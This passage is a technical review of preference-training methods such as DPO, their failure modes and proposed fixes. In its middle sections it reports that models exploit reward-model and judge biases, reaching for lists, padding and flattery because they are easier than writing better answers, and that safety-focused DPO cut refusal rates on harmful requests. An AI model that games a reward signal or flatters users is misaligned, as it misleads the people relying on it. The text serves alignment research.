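Xu and colleagues set up eight prompts and eight answers, with one correct answer for each prompt, and trained small neural networks on preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO made several uncovered answers more probable than they were under the reference model, including one that rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered answers, but PPO still gave them low probabilities and learned the correct answers. This suggests that the KL term, not a more accurate reward model, protected PPO. The experiment had only 64 combinations of prompt and answer, so its results may not hold for language models.

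### When both rated answers become less likely

The preferred answer often becomes less probable during DPO. This couldn't happen if the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, since a DPO step would then raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. A language model instead uses the same weights for all its answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, both rated answers could lose probability while the gap between them widened. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the two answers and reports a gradual decline, so the total for all other answers must rise.

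One explanation blames the SFT stage. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended. In later work, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out an identity for answers drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

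The right-hand side is negative whenever the model differs from the reference model. If the reference model reproduces the distribution of preferred answers after SFT, any change to the model must therefore lower the average log probability of those answers. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts, preferred and rejected answers both became less probable when SFT came first. Without SFT, the preferred answers stayed above their starting probability.

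But SFT can't be the only cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same fall in base models without SFT. They named it likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

The simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each answer was a single token, and each DPO run trained on one prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during a run, averaged over ten prompts.

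| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

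When the two tokens were opposites, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred one, such as "yes" for "Yes". When they were close in meaning, some of the probability went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. IPO gave similar results. The experiment is artificial, but it rules out several explanations because it had no other prompts to interfere and no long answers in which errors could build up.

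### Why similar answers cause displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, then scores each possible next token by comparing this list with the token's own list. In a very simple model, the hidden embedding could be a single number $t$, which the model multiplies by −1 to score "No", by −2 to score "Never" and by +1 to score "Yes".

The gap between the scores for "No" and "Never" is then $-t-(-2t)=t$, so training to prefer "No" increases $t$. If $t$ rises by 1, the score for "No" falls by 1 and the score for "Never" falls by 2, which widens the gap as intended. But the score for "Yes" also rises by 1. What the two rated tokens have in common cancels out of the gap, so training moves the model in the direction that separates them, and "Yes" is even further from "Never" in that direction than "No" is.

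Razin and colleagues prove a general version, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust every hidden embedding freely. For longer answers, they derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

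The first term is the inner product of the two sums and represents how much pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down the preferred one. The second term represents how much the upward push on the preferred answer raises its probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. If $S_w$ is (3, 0), the score is −9 for a rejected answer with $S_l$ at (0, 3) and 0 for one with $S_l$ at (3, 1). If the second rejected answer were twice as long, with $S_l$ at (6, 2), the score would be 9. The score therefore tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one, and a variant corrects for length.

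To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and this order held for every model. The preferred answers in the lowest-scoring subset gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the result. Calculating the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training, so developers can check their pairs in advance.

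CHES predicts how much probability a preferred answer will lose, but not which answers will gain it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains these gains, for DPO on a fixed dataset, by the squeezing effect. Pushing down an improbable answer raises the scores of the others roughly in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the gain goes to the answer the model was already most likely to write. After prolonged training, probability had concentrated on that answer, while preferred and unseen answers had both become less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the effect to pushing down rejected answers. It recommends a training method that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss, where this push grows fastest.

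The squeezing effect doesn't explain every case. In the OLMo test that trained the model to prefer "No" over "Never", "No" started as the most probable token and still lost almost all its probability. Whether an answer gains probability likely depends on both its starting probability and how the model represents it.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Displacement matters most when the unrated answers that gain probability are dangerous. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

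After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training aimed only to make the models safer, so a tradeoff with helpfulness does not explain the loss of safety.

This happened because both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained "No" over "Never". Making the rejected refusal less likely also made refusals in general less likely, and the probability of compliant answers rose. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

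These models had written both answers themselves, so displacement can occur even when the pairs closely match the model's own writing at the start of training.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on this set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Most of the high-scoring pairs were of the same type, so a developer might get much of the benefit by dropping that type without calculating any scores.

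A more recent study had nearly the opposite outcome. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied DPO to a public safety dataset, starting from base models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The preferred answers again became less probable, but the models became much more resistant to harmful requests. They also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. A falling probability is therefore a sign that the model is moving away from the rated answers, but one has to read its output to know what it writes instead.

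### When a falling probability does no harm

Preferred answers often lose probability even in training runs that improve the model, partly because that probability covers only one exact sequence of words. If every token in a 300-token answer becomes 1% less probable, the whole answer becomes about 20 times less probable, although the model may only be writing paraphrases of it.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether keeping the probability of preferred answers high helps. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other assistants on 433 varied prompts.

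Models that gave the preferred answers a higher probability did not reliably write better answers, and some wrote worse ones. A larger gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers did not reliably help either. The best models usually fell in the middle on both measures. Models that gave the preferred answers a slightly lower probability wrote more varied text and, early in training, better text. But on two sets of general-knowledge questions, which test factual recall, models that kept the preferred answers more probable scored higher.

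Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most probable next tokens for signs that the fall has gone too far. With DPO and IPO, probability first spread more evenly across these tokens, then began to concentrate on a few, and quality often peaked at that turning point. With the hinge loss, the sign was a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the text more random. Both signs are easy to monitor during training. The evidence is correlational, though, because the settings that changed the probabilities also changed the model in other ways.

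Lowering the probability of rejected answers may itself be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update and found that the half that lowers rejected answers began to influence out-of-distribution behaviour later in training. It suggests this may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. A remedy that suppressed this half of the update might lose that benefit.

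### Missing normalization and a few outlier tokens

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace displacement to the missing factor $Z(x)$. Without it, nothing in the loss keeps the combined probability of the two rated answers constant. In their example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the dataset contains only a preference for B over A. DPO might lower the probabilities of both A and B and raise that of C, even though the data contain no information about C. If A and B had to keep their combined probability of 0.7, training could still move them to 0.2 and 0.5, for example, but C would stay at 0.3.

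Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty for changing the combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The setting λ controls the penalty's strength. The bar means that each answer's probability is averaged per token (as a geometric mean), because otherwise small differences in length would dominate. The penalty acts only when the total rises or falls, whereas an added SFT loss always pushes the preferred answer's probability up.

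Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens lose probability. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in an answer had typically dropped by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less probable. A single such token makes the whole answer look far less likely, even if the model would still write most of it. This helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred answers appear to become much less likely. N-DPO greatly reduced these extreme drops and left the other tokens much as they were.

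The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests, after a correction for length. DPOP, an earlier remedy, adds a penalty when the preferred answer is less probable under the model being trained than under the reference model.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | N-DPO | DPO with SFT loss | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
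| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

N-DPO beat DPO with all three models. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, DPO lowered the Llama model's average by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. The poor results for the SFT loss and DPOP fit the finding that a high probability for preferred answers is not a good goal in itself. Other models wrote the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, the training set used here, and a strong starting model may get worse by copying them.

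The case for normalization as a general explanation is weaker. Im and colleagues added the same penalty to SimPO, which has no reference model in its loss. On the same measure, the penalty raised the OLMo model's score but slightly lowered the scores of the other two models.

Cherednichenko and Klypa use a stricter penalty, which discourages the model from giving any rated answer a different probability than the reference model does. In their tests, models trained this way resisted harmful requests almost as well as models trained with DPO, without DPO's extra refusals. Raising β also brought the model steadily closer to the reference model, whereas changing β in DPO had no such predictable effect.

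### Changing the divergence

A different remedy replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from a general family:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $f$ sets the charge for changing an answer's probability by a given factor $t$. KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$.

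The DPO loss provably doesn't correspond to a unique objective. One can derive it from the usual RLHF objective, which penalizes departures from the reference model across all possible answers, or from an objective that penalizes them only on answers in the dataset. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset.

Under the second objective, the optimum requires displacement if some unrated answer has at least as high a reward as the rated ones, which is likely when only two answers are rated. The optimum then lowers the probability of each rated answer at least to the point where its penalty is smallest. For $t\log t$, that point is $t=1/e$, so every rated answer, including the preferred one, keeps at most 37% of its original probability.

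To avoid this, $f$ must be smallest at $t=1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. The new loss looks like the DPO loss, except that β becomes $\beta/\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for each answer, where $\rho_\theta$ is again the answer's probability relative to the reference model. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pressure to raise it again.

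They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts for four epochs. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Win rate against starting model | SquaredPO | χ²PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| After 2 epochs | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| After 4 epochs | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Of the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. The summaries' probabilities still fell on average with SquaredPO, but much less, and the most extreme falls disappeared.

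SquaredPO clearly prevents the damage from long training. It is less clear that it improves the model much, because a win rate of 51% is barely better than no training, and DPO did at least as well after one epoch. DPO also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 29.6% to 29.2%. The researchers used settings suited to DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO. Their condition on $f$ is necessary but not proven sufficient, so a function that meets it might still allow displacement.

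### Using similar pairs instead of discarding them

Similar pairs can carry useful information, since two answers that differ only by one corrected error show exactly which change made the answer better. Two recent methods therefore keep them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes one of these, MixDPO, which accounts for each pair's difficulty instead of filtering out the hard ones. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPOP and DPO with an added SFT loss.

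*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps pairs of similar answers but doesn't apply a preference loss to them. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and combines the changes that pass into an update. This tests directly for what DPO was meant to achieve, so a change that made both answers less probable would fail. ComPO improved on existing direct methods across five families of models.

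### A related effect in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make good answers less likely by penalizing bad ones that resemble them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the rest. After a single update on one question, the correct answers often became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. In the worst cases, the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format, so the update penalized reasoning steps they shared with the correct answers.

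Removing the penalty on wrong answers made the probability of correct ones rise much more, but lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results by easing the penalty only on the tokens that most reduced the probability of correct answers. The effect can be worse in models that learn to use search tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes correct answers losing probability at an accelerating rate until training collapses.

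Displacement therefore occurs in reinforcement learning as well as in training on fixed pairs, but RLHF can correct some of it. If an unrated answer gains probability, the model will start to generate it, and training can then lower its probability, provided that the reward model gives the answer a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset cannot make this correction.

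## Length, format and majority taste in preference data

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If the better summaries in a dataset also tend to be slightly longer, a model could learn from the labels to write better summaries or just to write longer ones. Writing longer summaries is much easier to learn, and a model that learns it will still get most of the labels right. The mistake shows only when the model writes long summaries that are no better.

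### How a small difference in length doubled the answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied length bias in two public preference datasets. In a set of Reddit summaries, preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. In HH, Anthropic's set of conversations with an assistant, the averages were 79.6 and 75.7. After DPO on these pairs, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β led to longer answers.

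On the HH conversations, most of the lengthening happened within the first tenth of an epoch, by which point answers were nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training increased the length and the KL divergence but not the win rate.

To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, the score DPO in effect gives an answer. On the answers in the dataset, this score had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained model generated, length explained 30–46% of the score's variation. A check on held-out pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

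Some of that correlation arises because the implicit reward adds up one term per token. These terms are positive on average for a model's own samples, so longer answers tend to score higher even if the model has no length bias. The doubled answers are better evidence of a length bias than the correlation is.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression in their Pythia experiments:

$$\log\rho_\theta(x,y)=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

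Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\gamma$ is the fitted effect of each token, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when the model had stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model. This is consistent with the longer answers at low β, because a model can make its answers much longer while also changing in many other ways.

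Park and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF also become far wordier than the length gap between preferred and rejected responses in their preference data would suggest.

### Taking length out of the loss

The correction that Park and colleagues propose starts from the RLHF objective and charges the model α for every token, so the reward becomes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$. The algebra that produced the DPO loss then gives

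$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $h$ is again the change in the log odds between the two answers. Suppose that α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The added term is 0.5, so the formula gives the recorded choice a 62% chance before training has begun. The pair then gets a weight of 0.38 in the first update, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Length has already accounted for part of the label in the first case, so the model has less left to learn from it.

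With this loss, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. Win rates rose slightly on the conversations and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain appears when answers of the same length are compared. A corrected model with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of an ordinary DPO model with β at 0.5, but its win rate was close to 20% higher on the conversations and 15% higher on the summaries. In a two-epoch run on the conversations, the corrected model kept improving and finished ahead of the ordinary one, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

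*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length, and changes how it calculates an answer's likelihood so that extra length counts for less. Answers became 10–40% shorter and performance improved.

Neither method works for every bias, because the developer has to know which feature to correct for, and few features are as easy to measure as length. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length correction did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

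### Lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models and AI judges label many preference pairs, so their biases enter the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four open reward models and three proprietary judges for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the models'.

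The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The proprietary judges stood out on flattery, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

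The reward models had all learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one answer had a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances are mild, and some may be deserved, since careful answers often contain lists. But the reward models had strengthened these loose associations. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

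Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. Scores on a standard test of reward models held steady.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a strong bias towards a format. Online DPO then exploited the bias, because adding bold text or a list is easier than improving an answer. Unlike training on a fixed dataset, online DPO keeps evaluating the model's current outputs. This is an advantage, but each evaluation also gives the model another opportunity to learn which features raise its score.

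### The choice of judge

AI judges differ in their bias towards longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer had been padded without adding anything useful. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores indicate a preference for the padded answer, the models ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Two Gemini models also favoured padding, one almost as strongly as Llama, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Some preference for length is therefore justified, and a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be no better.

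A developer who picks a judge by its agreement with human labels may miss these differences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes this point after comparing four judges and finding that only Skywork lacked a length bias. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on Skywork's data often disagreed with people about padded answers. Whether a judge looks biased evidently also depends on the test.

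Language models used as judges probably have many biases that nobody has thought to test for. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for them. One language model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to a suspected bias, the judge explains its mistakes, and the first model looks for new biases in the explanations. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges, including a preference for novel information. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest mistakes. The method kept only biases that raised the error rate on the same test, so the average was bound to be positive. Still, on a harder test built with this method, four of five strong judges did no better than chance.

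### When 70% of raters agree

Better labels could in principle remove all of these biases, but not the next one, which arises even if every rater honestly reports what they prefer.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, that the reference model is equally likely to write either, and that β is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The best model multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the odds of A over B become

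$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

The model turns the raters' 7 to 3 preference into one of 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β. The table shows how often the best model gives answer A.

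| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Leaving out RLHF does not cause this bias, because RLHF has the same optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) similarly proves that RLHF with a single reward model cannot align a language model with groups that want different things.

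It also isn't overfitting to a chance run of labels, because the labels here match the raters perfectly, and a million more labels would give the same ratio of 4,800 to 1.

Real training stops short of the optimum but moves in this direction. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) divided test pairs by whether the preferred answer reflected a majority or a minority view in the data. During DPO, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers grew for the majority's pairs. For the minority's pairs, the gap started out negative, meaning that the model ranked the rejected answer higher, and became more negative during training.

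Whether amplifying the majority is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If three in ten misread a sum, the model should not reflect their answers, and amplifying the majority cancels out their errors as a vote would. But if they hold a different view on how to reduce inequality, amplification removes that view from the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% between raters in the HH data, much of it thought to be noise. A developer cannot tell from the labels alone which kind of disagreement the data contains.

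Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One keeps the model near the reference model, and the other rewards varied output and has its own setting. With that setting at 1, the example above gives 70% and 30% whatever the value of β. In practice, answers got worse at such high settings, and a compromise between proportional answers and ordinary DPO worked best.

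### Training for the worst-served group

If a developer knows which group each label came from, another option is to stop averaging over the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group's name to the prompt and minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

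Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the preference pairs from group $g$. The paper shortens the method's name to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning algorithm of that name. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so each group has a weight. When the algorithm draws a pair, it raises the weight of that pair's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to that group's weight. It also corrects for group size, so a small group doesn't count for less because its pairs come up less often. The same scheme works with the IPO loss.

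In tests on artificial data with two groups, this method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO or IPO. It also beat the simpler remedy of giving small groups more weight, which can't help when the groups are the same size but one group's preferences are harder to learn.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the most popular option in that country, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-served group and narrowed the gap between groups. The algorithm gave more weight to two countries that were behind before preference training, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

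This small test measures how well the model ranks survey options, not what it writes. The design also still favors the majority within each country. It treats each country's most popular answer as that country's preference, so a Nigerian who disagrees with most Nigerians is no better off. The method needs a group label for every pair and every later user, and it can lower average performance. It has no significant advantage when groups are about equally large and equally easy to learn.

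### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for effects on groups that no one had set out to favour or harm. They compared base, SFT and final versions of 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. Of the final models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr were trained with DPO, Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, and Starling with reinforcement learning using a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences.

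In the dialect test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Nigerian or Indian English and had to guess the secret word. The base models were right only about 5–8% of the time, with almost no difference between dialects. SFT improved accuracy on all three dialects, but not equally.

| Gain in accuracy from SFT, in percentage points | American | Nigerian | Indian |
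|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

The gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1% during SFT. Preference training changed much less, although Zephyr's DPO stage significantly improved the American results. SFT may have exposed an existing inequality rather than created one, because a model that almost always fails can't show much difference between dialects.

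Results in other languages were mostly good. On a reading test in nine languages, no model got significantly worse in any language, and most improved. On a second test, which asked models to find an answer in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got worse in six of the nine. The SFT data may explain the difference. About 13% of Tülu's examples were not in English, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's, even though Tülu's developers had meant to train an English assistant. Tülu's data had only 71 examples in Bengali and Zephyr's had none, and every final model got worse at Bengali on the second test.

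On survey questions about global issues, all the models moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian respondents than to American ones, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to the Americans. Agreement with Germany and Australia changed about as much as agreement with the United States. RLHF did not prevent the shift, which appeared in models trained with and without it.

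Ryan and colleagues also asked Starling's reward model to score statements about 181 countries, using 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. It rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States, and its ranking correlated at 0.85 with a 2023 poll of Americans. Yet the language model trained with it ranked countries much as its base model had, probably because preference training included few questions of this kind. A biased reward model or judge therefore does the most damage on the subjects that the training prompts cover.

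### Why ordinary preference pairs barely change opinions

*Value Drifts* helps explain why SFT had so much more influence than preference training. Throughout training, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed these positions quickly, in directions that depended on the dataset. Models trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, became more neutral, and those trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, became more supportive of whatever the question proposed. Subsequent training with DPO or RLHF on two standard preference datasets changed the models' positions little. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style.

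The researchers next built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer from a small Llama model by 53 percentage points, while RLHF left it unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did let RLHF move the model further. In this case, leaving out RLHF may make a slant in the data matter more, though a different β could narrow the difference.

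More recent surveys still find that models match public opinion better in some countries than in others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 questions from the World Values Survey and found that models matched opinion well in only a few countries. It tested finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced the result.

### Newer tests on dialect

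*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) supports the suspicion that the dialect gap begins before SFT. Problems written in African American English were harder for all nine base models to predict than the same problems in Standard American English. The chat versions of these models were about three percentage points less accurate on the African American English problems, a larger loss than random typing errors caused. Ten reward models showed no consistent bias that could explain this. On average they favoured Standard American English in problems about algorithms and African American English in problems about planning, and both effects were small. Such reward models are unlikely to correct the gap.

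DPO may do little to change more hidden attitudes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested which traits and jobs models associate with speakers of a dialect. Most of Mistral's associations did not change significantly after post-training, and Llama 3's were only slightly easier to shift.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and tracked how ten open model families replied to them through SFT, DPO and, where it was used, RLVR. Their main measure is 1 if the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the versions themselves, and 0 if the replies don't differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.17 as a base model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.06 after DPO. For African American English, it scored 0.02 as a base model and almost zero after SFT, but it could still produce the dialect's features at more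 than half their natural rate when asked to use the dialect.

Although the models now reply to everyone in Standard English, Kou and colleagues also measured how much each training stage had raised the probability of a reply in the user's own variety, compared with a standard reply of the same content. After adjusting for length and each reply's earlier probability, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in all ten model families. The difference is small, about 2% per token. The evidence is also weaker than a result in all ten families suggests, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing some of the data, and their preregistered analysis gave a clear result in only two families. SFT showed the same contrast, so preference pairs are not its only source.

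Fewer than 1% of the prompts in two of the preference datasets contained recognizable dialect. Adding pairs in which the preferred reply used dialect had no effect on a 1-billion-parameter model until they made up a third of the data, and then the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. It had learned to favor dialect in general, much as other models learned to favor longer replies. Kou and colleagues got better results when they also included pairs in which the rejected reply used too much dialect, or any dialect with a Standard English speaker. The model then adapted to dialect users, even on features absent from the training pairs, and did not use detectably more dialect with anyone else. Kou and colleagues leave it to dialect speakers to say whether they want such replies.

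## Cognitive biases after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can also affect how a model weighs options or judges an argument when no social group is involved. Psychologists test for cognitive biases by asking two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used such tests to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias.

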